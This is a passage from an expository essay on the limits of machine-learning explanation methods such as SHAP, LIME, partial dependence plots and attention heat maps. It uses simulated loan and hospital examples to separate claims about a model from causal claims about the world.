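| Hospital patients with kidney disease | 50 (36%) | 100 (20%) |

In the town, kidney disease is twice as common among older adults as among younger ones. Among patients in the town's hospital, it is less common in the older group, because so many older patients are there for other reasons. Age and kidney disease both affect hospital admission, which makes admission a "collider", a variable that two others affect. Selecting cases by a collider can create or reverse a correlation between its causes.

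Insulin ranked first, although it has no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes is a confounder because it causes both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions. The model used insulin as a substitute for the missing diabetes diagnosis. If doctors acted on the plot and stopped prescribing insulin, they would not prevent any kidney disease and would probably harm their patients.

The plot was still right that younger patients in the simulated hospital had more kidney disease, and a model for use in similar hospitals should take that into account. Carriero and colleagues therefore also warn against judging a model by whether its plot looks medically sensible. A doctor who rejected this model because of the plot's age row would be rejecting a good diagnostic tool.

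Carriero and colleagues designed the simulation to produce these problems, so it cannot show how often published plots mislead. It does show that the problems can occur even when a model predicts well. In the simulation, a reader can check each row against the known causes, but a real medical model may have hundreds of features and no agreed causal diagram.

### Important features and correlated features

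Even calling the plot a "description" can mislead readers if they take it to mean that the plot ranks features by how strongly they correlate with the outcome. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, simulated 10,000 cases with eight features. One feature caused the outcome through an intermediate variable and correlated with it at 0.92. Vowels trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on all eight. Both SHAP and the forest's own importance scores attributed nearly all the importance to a different feature, which was an effect of the outcome, and made the feature with the 0.92 correlation look irrelevant.

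The opposite can happen too. Afroogh and colleagues discuss "suppressor variables", which help a model although they have no correlation with the outcome. Suppose that a blood reading rises with both the severity of a disease and the patient's age, and that age and severity are unrelated:

reading = severity + age

The best estimate of severity is then the reading minus age. A model that learns this rule relies heavily on age, so an importance plot will rank age highly, even though older patients are no sicker than younger ones.

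An importance plot thus reflects what a feature contributes given the model's other features. To find out which variables go together with an outcome, Vowels recommends measuring each association directly with mutual information, which also detects curved relations.

### Why a transparent model has the same problem

Rudin's remedy for unfaithful explanations is to use models simple enough to read directly. This removes any doubt about what the model computes, but readers can still mistake its coefficients for causal effects. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) describes this mistake in epidemiology, where a paper's first table usually summarizes the study data and its second lists the results of a regression. Readers commit the fallacy when they treat every coefficient in the second table as the causal effect of its variable.

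DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a page from a website about causal diagrams, uses a case in which one variable affects an outcome and a single confounder affects both. With invented numbers, and with smoking now also harming the kidneys directly, such a case might be

blood pressure = 2 × smoking + other causes

kidney damage = 3 × blood pressure + 1 × smoking + other causes

If the other causes of kidney damage are unrelated to blood pressure and smoking, regressing damage on those two variables will recover the coefficients 3 and 1. The 3 is the effect of raising blood pressure by one unit. An extra unit of smoking adds 1 unit of damage directly, but it also raises blood pressure by 2, which adds another 6, so its total effect is 7. Someone who compared the coefficients would think that a unit of smoking did a third as much damage as a unit of blood pressure, when it does more than twice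 as much.

The regression estimates blood pressure's effect correctly because it holds smoking, the confounder, fixed. But it also holds blood pressure fixed, so its estimate of smoking's total effect is wrong, because it omits the harm smoking does through blood pressure, which is most of the harm it does. As *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out, a single regression applies the same adjustments to every variable, although different variables need different ones. Researchers should hold confounders fixed but not colliders, and they should not hold intermediate variables fixed if they want the total effect.

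The usual solution is to fit a separate model for each causal question. *Reflection on modern methods*, an article on regression for prognosis and intervention, also recommends this. Carriero and colleagues think that a typical medical regression meets the assumptions needed to interpret at most one variable causally, usually the treatment. A bee-swarm plot encourages readers to wrongly interpret even more variables causally, because it displays all the features together and ranks them.

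### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Afroogh and colleagues sort the possible errors into a two-by-two matrix. One axis separates causal relations from correlations, and the other separates explanations of the model from explanations of the world. The examples in this version come from the loan and kidney models.

| | Offered as an explanation of the model | Offered as an explanation of the world |
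|---|---|---|
| Causal relation in the model | Type 1: correctly identifies what affects the output ("Raising the debt entry raises the score") | Type 3: is right about the model but wrongly implies that the same cause operates in the world ("Insulin causes kidney disease") |
| Correlation in the model | Type 2: wrongly presents a correlation as a cause of the output ("Raising the rent entry raises the score") | Type 4: presents a correlation as the reason for a real outcome ("High rents make people default") |

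Only type 1 is free of error. A better explanation method could prevent type 2, for instance by changing the rent entry and recording what happens to the score. It would not prevent type 3, because the kidney model does respond to the insulin entry, so the claim about the model is already true. The missing information is about patients, and further work on the model cannot supply it.

The matrix has no cell for a causal claim about the world that started from a graph and turned out to be true. Afroogh and colleagues, who want research to move beyond explainable AI, still allow that feature attributions can provide "hypothesis-generating hints". They would accept a stronger claim only with evidence of the causal structure and evidence that the relation holds in different environments.

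Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, report Alex London's argument that doctors often work successfully from well-tested associations without robust causal models, and that accuracy should therefore come before explanation. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, by contrast, accept a causal claim in medicine only when it has both statistical support and a known mechanism. Mattioli and Pelillo think a feature attribution may be enough for telling a patient her risk, but not for justifying a treatment.

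### Models built to find causes

The limits described so far apply to models trained only to predict. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman argues that models built for causal inference can explain the world better. Woodward holds that explaining something means citing its causes and how it would change if they changed. If he is right, a model that correctly estimates causal relations supplies an explanation. Causal inference has two steps, and machine learning can help with both.

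The first step is to draw a diagram of which variables affect which. One family of methods starts with a line between every pair of variables, then removes the line between any two that are independent once certain others are held fixed. With the barometer data, such a method would remove the line between barometer and storm and leave both connected to pressure. It could not add the arrowheads, because the statistics would be the same if the needle controlled the pressure.

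Sometimes the data do determine the direction of the arrows. In the simulated population as a whole, hypertension and diabetes are unrelated, but they are correlated among people with kidney disease. This pattern shows that kidney disease is a collider, so both arrows must point to it.

Other methods score whole diagrams by how well they fit the data. These methods always return a complete diagram, but it may be wrong. Buijsman describes a test of one such method, based on neural networks. Over 100 runs, it found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It also included the same false arrow in 95 of the runs.

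Once researchers have a diagram, they can estimate the size of an effect. Buijsman's main example is double machine learning, which uses two equations:

outcome = θ × treatment + g(other variables) + error

treatment = m(other variables) + error

Here θ is the effect of the treatment, while g and m can be complicated functions. One model predicts the treatment from the other variables, and a second predicts the outcome from the same variables. Subtracting each prediction from the true value leaves the part those variables do not account for. The estimate of θ is the slope of the line relating these two leftovers.

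In the simulated hospital, researchers could use double machine learning to estimate insulin's effect on kidney disease while controlling for diabetes. Among patients with the same diabetes status, insulin has no relation to kidney disease, so the estimate should correctly be near zero. But if nobody had recorded diabetes, the method would wrongly attribute kidney disease to insulin, as a reader of the bee-swarm plot might. Double machine learning removes the influence of confounders that researchers measure and include, but they cannot be sure from the data alone that they have found them all.

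Buijsman's scientific example is a 2022 study of chemical dispersants, which clean-up crews use on oil spills. Cao and colleagues drew a causal diagram and estimated its effects with double machine learning. They found that dispersants increased the number and productivity of the cells that break down oil. Dispersants slowed the oil's breakdown at low salinity but helped it at high salinity. If the diagram is right, we can use these results to answer what-if questions about using dispersants in fresher or saltier water, which we could not do with a ranking of features by importance.

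An ordinary predictive model offers no such route. Buijsman recalls a well-known model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. In the training data, hospitals had sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Buijsman treats the extra care as a confounder. It could also count as an intermediate step, since asthma triggers it, in which case asthma might really lower the risk under that hospital policy. Either way, using the score to decide who needs intensive care would be dangerous, because the low risk depends on that care.

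Researchers have begun to extract small causal diagrams from large predictive networks. Buijsman expects these diagrams to inherit such errors, so one extracted from the pneumonia model would show asthma reducing the risk of death. The diagram could still be useful as a hypothesis to test.

### Testing a hypothesis that came from a graph

Boge and Mosig (2025) develop this idea in *Put it to the Test* by separating what information a model has picked up from how it works inside. For example, particle physicists removed information about certain physical quantities from a network's data. The network's performance collapsed, which was evidence that it had been using those quantities, but the experiment showed nothing about how it used them.

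A graph can similarly draw attention to a pattern that has a cause in the world. Combined with other knowledge of the subject, it may suggest a hypothesis about that cause. Shmueli already listed this among the scientific uses of predictive modelling, since large data sets contain patterns researchers would not have thought to look for. Carriero and colleagues also accept this use. For Boge and Mosig, the explanation would come from the hypothesis, and the graph only helps researchers find it.

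They add a condition, which is that the hypothesis must make predictions that could fail. Checking the model on more data of the same kind is not enough, because those data may share the peculiarity that produced the pattern. Researchers need a new observation that the hypothesis predicts and its rivals rule out. Boge and Mosig borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

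power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

It runs from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E.

The insulin row of the plot, for example, fits two hypotheses. One is that insulin damages the kidneys, and the other is that diabetes causes both the damage and the prescription. A trial could randomly assign diabetic patients to insulin or to another drug known not to affect the kidneys. The insulin group should develop more kidney disease if insulin does the damage, but the groups should not differ if diabetes does. Suppose researchers would give the diabetes hypothesis a probability of 0.9 after finding no difference and 0.1 after finding one. Its power to explain a finding of no difference is then (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If these are the only two hypotheses, the insulin hypothesis scores −0.8 for the same finding.

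Studies meet Boge and Mosig's condition to different degrees. In one, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tissue that contained tumours, and used a heat map to show which regions mattered most. The map suggested that the network was detecting cancerous cells, but the network might have been responding to bright pixels instead. To find out, they stained the tissue with dyes that reveal tumours, and the results agreed with the first hypothesis. This was a proper test against new evidence, but Boge and Mosig point out that it showed what the network based its classifications on and nothing new about cancer.

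Another network identified a genetic subtype of tumour, and its heat maps highlighted tissue that biologists already associated with the subtype. The existing theory supplied almost all of the explanation. The maps were consistent with it but did not lead to a new prediction that could have counted against it.

The case that Boge and Mosig consider successful comes from drug research. Some molecules act on two biological targets instead of one, and chemists would like to know why. Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests to tell the two kinds of molecule apart, then used Shapley values to find which parts of a molecule influenced the classification. For some molecules, the highlighted atoms formed caffeine. The few single-target molecules that contained caffeine were nearly all misclassified, which suggests that the models relied on it.

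This led to the hypothesis that, in a certain class of molecules, a caffeine component causes action on both targets. The hypothesis has a limited range, because an earlier study had found that a model trained on one pair of targets usually did no better than guessing on another pair. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study of a different set of caffeine-based molecules that also acted on the same two targets.

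Boge and Mosig's claim that this left the caffeine hypothesis as the only reasonable explanation seems too strong. The older study extends the pattern to new molecules, which makes it less likely to have been an accident of the original sample. But finding more caffeine-based molecules with two targets does not show what would happen without the caffeine. To establish that, Boge and Mosig propose that chemists alter the caffeine component and check whether the molecule still acts on both targets. Where that is impractical, they suggest comparing large and varied groups of molecules with and without caffeine.

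## Does a graph of inputs against outputs explain the model?

An analyst can test whether a model's output depends on one of its inputs by entering any combination of values, then changing only that input and running the model again. This requires only a computer and usually takes less than a second, whereas testing whether caffeine makes a molecule act on two targets requires a chemistry laboratory.

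The main reason to think that some graphs explain a model is that the inputs cause the output, as Janzing and colleagues stress. An analyst who changes an input therefore needs no other causal knowledge to interpret the result, and hidden confounders do not distort it.

In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) write that existing methods mainly study how inputs correlate with outputs, and that correlations cannot establish which input is responsible. They propose treating each input like a medical treatment and estimating its average effect on the output from a large sample of inputs and outputs. They weight the cases so that this input no longer correlates with the others. But anyone who can run the model can find the effect more directly by changing the input, and several popular methods already do this.

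### Setting an entry and averaging the outputs

To draw a partial dependence plot for rent, an analyst

1. overwrites every applicant's rent entry with the same value, say −2, and leaves the other entries alone;
2. runs the model on all the altered records and averages the outputs;
3. repeats this for other values of rent and joins the averages into a curve.

For the bank's model, whose output is twice the debt, the curve for rent is flat at 0 and the curve for debt rises by 2 per standard deviation. Statisticians also draw M-plots, which show the average output among the applicants who actually have each rent. The M-plot for rent would rise by 1.6 per standard deviation. Both rent plots show an average output against rent, so readers need to know how the analyst made each one to interpret it.

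*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show "natural direct effects", the effects of changing one variable while the others keep the values they already had. It also proposes a total dependence plot, in which the other variables respond to the change. For example, moving to a flat that is one standard deviation cheaper would lower an applicant's score by 1.6 if high rents drive people into debt, but would not change it if they don't. To draw this plot, an analyst therefore needs a causal diagram of the applicants' finances, which she cannot get by running the model.

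The averaging can also hide things. Consider a different model:

output = debt × rent

Raising the debt entry by 1 raises the output by 1 for an applicant with a rent of 1 and lowers it by 1 for an applicant with a rent of −1. The partial dependence curve for debt averages over applicants, and since the average rent is 0, the curve is flat even though debt affects nearly everyone's output. A separate curve for each applicant would show these effects.

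Permutation importance also changes the entries, but it measures accuracy. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, such as rent, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and records how much the model's error grows. Suppose the true risks in the bank's records are exactly twice the debts, so the model makes no errors. Shuffling the rents leaves the average squared error at 0, but shuffling the debts raises it to 8.

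A feature can affect the output and still have no permutation importance. If a model adds a column of random noise to its predictions, shuffling that column only replaces noise with other noise, so the error stays the same on average. Permutation importance therefore shows which features the model needs for its accuracy, and it can miss others that change the output.

### Fitting a straight line near one case

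*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", to explain individual predictions. The method generates many variations of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula with few features to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's medical example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

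LIME intervenes by running the model on altered inputs instead of collecting similar patients from the records. For the loan model, it gives coefficients close to 2 for debt and 0 for rent. With a more complicated model, the line depends on how far the variations extend from the case and which ones the random sampling produces. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty from this sampling.

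### Dividing one output among the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. Its rule for doing so comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley's work on dividing a team's winnings among its players. A player's Shapley value is the change in the team's winnings when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join.

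In SHAP the players are features, and the winnings are the output we would expect if we knew only some of the applicant's entries. Write *v* for this expected output. With two features there are two orders, so debt's share is

½ [v(debt) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(debt and rent) − v(rent)]

Rent's share is the same with the two features swapped. Shapley's rule does not specify what to assume about unknown entries. Marginal (or interventional) SHAP fills them in from the whole population, regardless of the known entries, while conditional (or observational) SHAP fills them in from applicants who share the known entries.

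One applicant has a debt of 1, a rent of 1 and a score of 2. Debt and rent correlate at 0.8, so people with a rent of 1 have an average debt of 0.8 and an average score of 1.6.

| Known entries | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Debt = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rent = 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Marginal SHAP gives

debt: ½ (2 − 0) + ½ (2 − 0) = 2

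rent: ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (2 − 2) = 0

Conditional SHAP gives

debt: ½ (2 − 0) + ½ (2 − 1.6) = 1.2

rent: ½ (1.6 − 0) + ½ (2 − 2) = 0.8

Both divisions add up to 2, the difference between her score and the average. But conditional SHAP attributes 40% of her score to rent, which the model didn't use to compute it.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to estimate. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right definition, because it matches what happens when someone sets the known inputs by intervention. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

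Chen and colleagues reply that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of SHAP value, and reset up to ten features to their averages in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. The conditional ranking gave some credit to features that the model hardly used, so resetting those features had little effect on the prediction.

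The conditional version did better in their other experiment, which used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP spread credit across each group, including the genes the lasso had ignored, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

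This is weak support for conditional SHAP as an explanation of a model, since the aim was to learn about genes. Chen and colleagues also did about as well with marginal SHAP by switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) holds that conditional SHAP is true to both the model and the data. It recommends marginal SHAP for a court and conditional SHAP for a hospital, and shows how to split a conditional value into a feature's direct effect and its effect through related features. In the loan example, rent's 0.8 would consist entirely of its effect through related features.

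The split is useful because the applicant's rent really is informative about her score, and the 0.8 reflects this. An auditor might want to know this if the feature were not rent but a protected characteristic that the bank had left out of the model. Chen and colleagues suggest such a use, though they note that a simple correlation analysis would also work. But it is a mistake to read the 0.8 as the effect of the rent entry, because that effect is zero.

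Disagreement between two methods therefore does not prove that either is wrong. Sarpong and Commey describe a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every method relies on assumptions, which researchers should report along with the graph.

### An input that matters without correlating

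Rent correlates with the loan model's output but does not affect it. The opposite can also happen. Suppose that *s* and *n* are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a model works as follows:

x1 = s + n

x2 = n

output = x1 − x2

The two *n* terms cancel, so the output is *s*. The output has no correlation with x2, and a scatter plot of the two shows no pattern. Yet raising x2 by 1 while holding x1 fixed lowers the output by 1.

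A sound engineer might use such a model to clean up a recording. One microphone picks up a singer and the room's hum, a second picks up only the hum, and subtracting the second signal from the first leaves the voice. The second signal is a suppressor variable, like the patient's age in the earlier blood-reading example.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for the results that common methods give on models of this kind. Partial dependence plots, permutation importance, LIME and both versions of SHAP generally give the suppressor some importance, while M-plots give it none. The importance can be large. For example, if *s* is 1 and *n* is −1, then x1 is 0, x2 is −1 and the output is 1. Marginal SHAP assigns the whole output to the suppressor, x2, because x1 is at its average.

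Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard this as a failure. They want a method to mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome the model predicts, since this is what most users take "important" to mean. They also observe that in an example like this one, changing x2 in the world would not affect the output. A louder hum would reach both microphones and still cancel out. They think such cases make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

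The difficulty eases once we specify the change. Altering x2, the signal from the second microphone, changes the output, but making the room noisier does not. A method that assigns importance to x2 is therefore right about the model. Haufe and colleagues' warning to users still holds, though. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, an importance score can't show whether the model is marking women down or subtracting an irrelevant difference between men's and women's scores on some test.

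Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical case. Doctors test patients for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but some patients have eaten breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Suppose a patient has a blood sugar reading of 130 after breakfast. If the meal contained 100 grams of carbohydrates, we would expect a reading of about 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, so the patient is probably healthy. If it contained only 10 grams, we would expect 89 or 129, so the patient probably has diabetes. For the same reading, a good model must therefore lower its estimate of the chance of diabetes when breakfast was larger. A SHAP plot then shows carbohydrates counting against diabetes, and a reader might wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects people from the disease.

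To prevent this, Martin and Haufe change the Shapley calculation so that it treats the other features as set by intervention in a causal diagram of the patient. Carbohydrates then get no credit, which is correct about diabetes. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the model behaves, because the model's output does fall when a clerk enters a larger breakfast.

Examining one feature at a time does not avoid the problem either, as Martin and Haufe also stress. If two independent features are each equally likely to be +1 or −1 and the outcome is their product, neither feature correlates with the outcome, although together they determine it.

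### The Bank of England staff experiment

In June 2026 Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members, published a test of these methods in *Explainability in machine learning*. They generated two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one set and correlated in the other, with a median correlation strength of only about 0.20. In both sets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

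They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model (which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and a neural network to each data set. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance, and compared each ranking with the weights that had generated the data. A rank agreement of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. They repeated the procedure 500 times.

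Agreement was close to 1 when the features were independent. When they were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the method and model, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest weights dropped out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods become unreliable and can give users a false sense of how a model works. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it judges the methods against the process that generated the data, and a model trained on correlated features may not have learned that process. Suppose an outcome depends only on feature *a*, feature *b* is nearly identical to *a*, and a model learns to predict with the average of the two. Partial dependence would correctly show that the model relies equally on both, but its result for *b* would count as an error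 in the experiment.

A mismatch could therefore mean that the method misdescribed the model, or that it accurately described a model that differs from the process behind the data. Comparing the rankings with the fitted models would help to separate the two. This is easy for linear regression, where marginal SHAP has a simple form that Chen and colleagues give:

share of a feature = its coefficient × (its value − its average)

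Correlations between features do not appear in this formula. If all the features have the same distribution, ranking them by the average size of their shares gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their fitted coefficients. Any disagreement between that order and the true weights would have to come from the fitting or from the software's approximation of SHAP.

The result still matters for a bank that wants to know what drives defaults, since its staff would read the rankings as facts about borrowers. The simulated hospital led to the same warning. Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting importance for groups of related features and studying how outputs respond to "what if" changes in the inputs. The second suggestion would keep partial dependence plots in use, because analysts make them by changing inputs in this way.

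### What a single score leaves open

A more serious objection applies even when the method intervenes and the features are independent. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up a neural network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the case in question.

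The simplest example is two models that predict risk from debt alone. Both give a score of 2 to an applicant with a debt of 1, and both have an average output of 0. Completeness therefore requires SHAP to assign debt a value of 2 in both cases. But the first model's output might be rising at that point, while the second's might have peaked at a lower debt and be falling. Paying off a little debt would then help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second, despite the identical SHAP values.

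Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version. Choose any two ways in which the output might respond to small changes in a feature. If the class of models is rich enough, it contains one model that responds in the first way and another that responds in the second, and both receive the same score. Let sensitivity be the probability that a user detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity the probability that the user rules it out when the model lacks it. For a user who has only the score, the guaranteed values obey

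specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The user therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing.

The theorem assumes that the models can represent functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can, and that the average includes some cases outside the neighbourhood of interest. Linear models are an exception, because their scores reveal their coefficients. The theorem also describes the worst case, so trained models might behave better than the ones in the proof.

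Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of them tabular and three made up of images. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked these predictions by changing the feature and running the network. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, no method did noticeably better than guessing.

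Their remedy is to ask a precise question and run the model many times. In one example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% would change the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of sensitive models without ever misclassifying an insensitive one as sensitive.

### Models that add up their features

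A plot of many SHAP values can show patterns that are not visible in a single value. In the example with one feature, the SHAP value at each level of debt is the model's output minus a constant, so plotting it for many applicants would show how the output rises and falls with debt.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show how far this extends. A generalised additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds the results:

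output = g(debt) + h(rent) + …

Each feature's function can have any shape, but no feature changes the effect of another. Call the function for debt g. Under marginal SHAP, learning an applicant's debt replaces the average value of g with its value for her, whatever else we know about her. Debt's share is therefore g(debt) minus the average of g. A plot of these shares against debt has exactly the same shape as g, even when debt and rent correlate. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on a trained model, and the plotted shares lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

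Conditional SHAP has this property only if the features are independent. Otherwise, learning the applicant's debt also changes what we expect her rent to be, so the method attributes some of rent's effect to debt.

When features interact, Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features involved, and this loses information. Suppose that debt and rent are independent, and compare two models:

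A: output = debt × rent

B: output = ½ debt + ½ rent

For an applicant with debt 1 and rent 1, models A and B both output 1, and SHAP assigns 0.5 to each feature in both models. If rent is −1 instead, A outputs −1 and B outputs 0. A feature may also get a SHAP value of zero while taking part in several interactions, because its shares of those interactions cancel out.

Bordt and von Luxburg extend SHAP with separate terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of features. The extended version recovers the model exactly if it includes groups as large as the model's largest interactions. But ten features already form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and the random forest they examined relied on very large groups. Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog about a talk by von Luxburg, concluded that researchers can prove these techniques work in simple settings, where people hardly need an explanation,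 but can guarantee little of use for deep networks.

### Applicants who could not exist

Methods that change one entry and keep the others can produce absurd cases. Setting everyone's rent to a very high value includes people with almost no debt, and shuffling a column of body weights may give a small child the weight of an adult. Some researchers therefore prefer conditional methods, which stay close to cases that occur. These researchers argue that a model's output for an impossible person is irrelevant to how it treats real people, and that a flexible model may behave erratically where it had no training data.

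Sometimes only impossible cases can show what a model does. Janzing and colleagues describe a model with two features that are each 0 or 1 and are always equal in the data. The model outputs the first feature. A model that copied the second feature instead would give the same output for every real case. An analyst running the two models can tell them apart only by entering a 1 and a 0 together, a combination that never occurs. Conditional SHAP divides the credit equally between the features, whichever one the model copies.

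The better answer depends on whether the unusual combinations could occur. Which of the two features the model uses makes no practical difference if both are copies of the same database field, but it matters if a clerk can mistype one or an applicant can change one without the other. Chen and colleagues hope that researchers will find ways to rewrite models in terms of independent factors, so that an analyst could change one without creating an impossible case.

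### Which graph for which question

For an applicant to the bank with debt 1 and rent 1, the methods give these answers about rent:

| Method | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter plot or M-plot | What is the average score of applicants with this rent? | 1.6 |
| Partial dependence plot | What would the average score be if a clerk entered this rent for everyone? | 0 |
| Total dependence plot | What would the average score be if everyone really paid this rent and their debts adjusted? | 1.6 if rent drives debt, 0 if it has no effect on debt |
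| Permutation importance | How much accuracy would the model lose if a clerk shuffled the rents? | None |
| LIME | Roughly how fast does the score change as the rent entry moves away from hers? | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP | How much does entering her rent add to the expected score, averaged over orders? | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | How much does learning her rent add to the expected score, averaged over orders? | 0.8 |
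| Running the model on her altered record | What would her score be with a different rent entry? | 2, as before |

The scatter plot, the M-plot and conditional SHAP show what we should expect when we learn someone's rent, so they cannot support a what-if claim about the model. The other methods can support such claims, each for a particular kind of change. By Woodward's standard, a partial dependence plot is a modest explanation of the model's average behaviour, because it shows how that average would change if the entries were different.

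A rejected applicant wants to know how a change would affect her own score, and the surest way to find out is to run the model on her record with that change. A partial dependence plot would work equally well if the model were additive, because her score would then change by exactly as much as the average. With a model like debt × rent, she would conclude from the flat curve for debt that paying off her debt makes no difference, when it would lower her score.

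## Do correlations inside a neural network explain what it does?

Running a model on altered inputs can establish what it computes but not how it computes it. The tiny loan network, whose two units compute debt + rent and debt − rent, gives the same scores as the bank's formula. An analyst therefore has to look inside the network to find out which calculation it performs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know all the weights in a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), can measure all its activity exactly, and can repeat any experiment perfectly. But researchers have no general way to turn this data into an account that a person can follow. Most of their tools start by looking for correlations between the network's activity and something people already understand, such as a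 word, a label or a description in English.

### "Attention is not explanation"

Attention became popular as an explanation of language models because it seemed to come free with the model. A network that classifies film reviews turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer gives each vector h a weight α and passes on the weighted average:

summary = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

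Attention weights are positive and add up to 1. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention in 2015 to make networks more accurate, and did not claim that people could interpret it. Other researchers nevertheless began to plot the weights as heat maps over the text. If "dreadful" had a large weight, they took the word to be a reason the network classified the text as negative.

Two papers challenged this practice in 2019. In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of trained networks. In some cases they could shuffle the weights at random without making the network perform worse. They also found very different weights that still produced the same output. Since these weights would give a very different heat map, Jain and Wallace concluded that nobody should rely on the original map as an explanation. Serrano and Smith set weights to zero instead,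 and in some cases could remove more than 90% of them without affecting performance.

This may happen because earlier layers mix information between words, so the vector for "the" may already contain much of the information in the vector for "dreadful". If all the vectors were identical, any set of weights in the formula would give the same average.

In their reply, "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that some of the test tasks were so easy that networks did just as well with equal attention weights on every word. Such tasks cannot test whether attention matters when a network depends on it. They also objected to changing the attention weights while the rest of the network stayed frozen, because training adjusts all the layers together. When they allowed only weights consistent with a whole trained model, they could change them much less without changing the output.

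Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, analysed this exchange using Woodward's interventionism. They agree that the experiments attempted interventions, but deny that these interventions were "surgical", meaning that all other relevant variables were held fixed. The attention layer depends on a long series of earlier calculations, and in their view nobody can isolate the layer from those calculations. They conclude that attention weights can never causally explain a network's output. Heat maps may still give people a sense of understanding, but Grimsley and colleagues call the causal stories people draw from them "causal fake news". They advise researchers to look for non-causal explanations, like the mathematical explanation of the Königsberg bridges problem.

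Their claim of impossibility seems too strong. A programmer can overwrite an attention weight without changing any earlier calculation. The later calculations do not have to stay fixed, because the weight affects the output through them. The experiments therefore show what would have happened with different weights. For some networks and texts, the output would have been the same even with quite different ones, so the original weights do not explain it.

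Grimsley and colleagues are more convincing when they point to the earlier layers. The weight on the fifth vector applies to all the information the network has gathered in that vector, which may come from the whole sentence. A heat map that shows this weight over the fifth word can lead readers to credit that word alone.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. To look for knowledge of grammar in a language model, researchers might record its activity at each word, label the words as nouns, verbs and so on, and train a probe to predict the labels from the activity. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activity contains information about parts of speech, but this alone does not show that the network uses that information.

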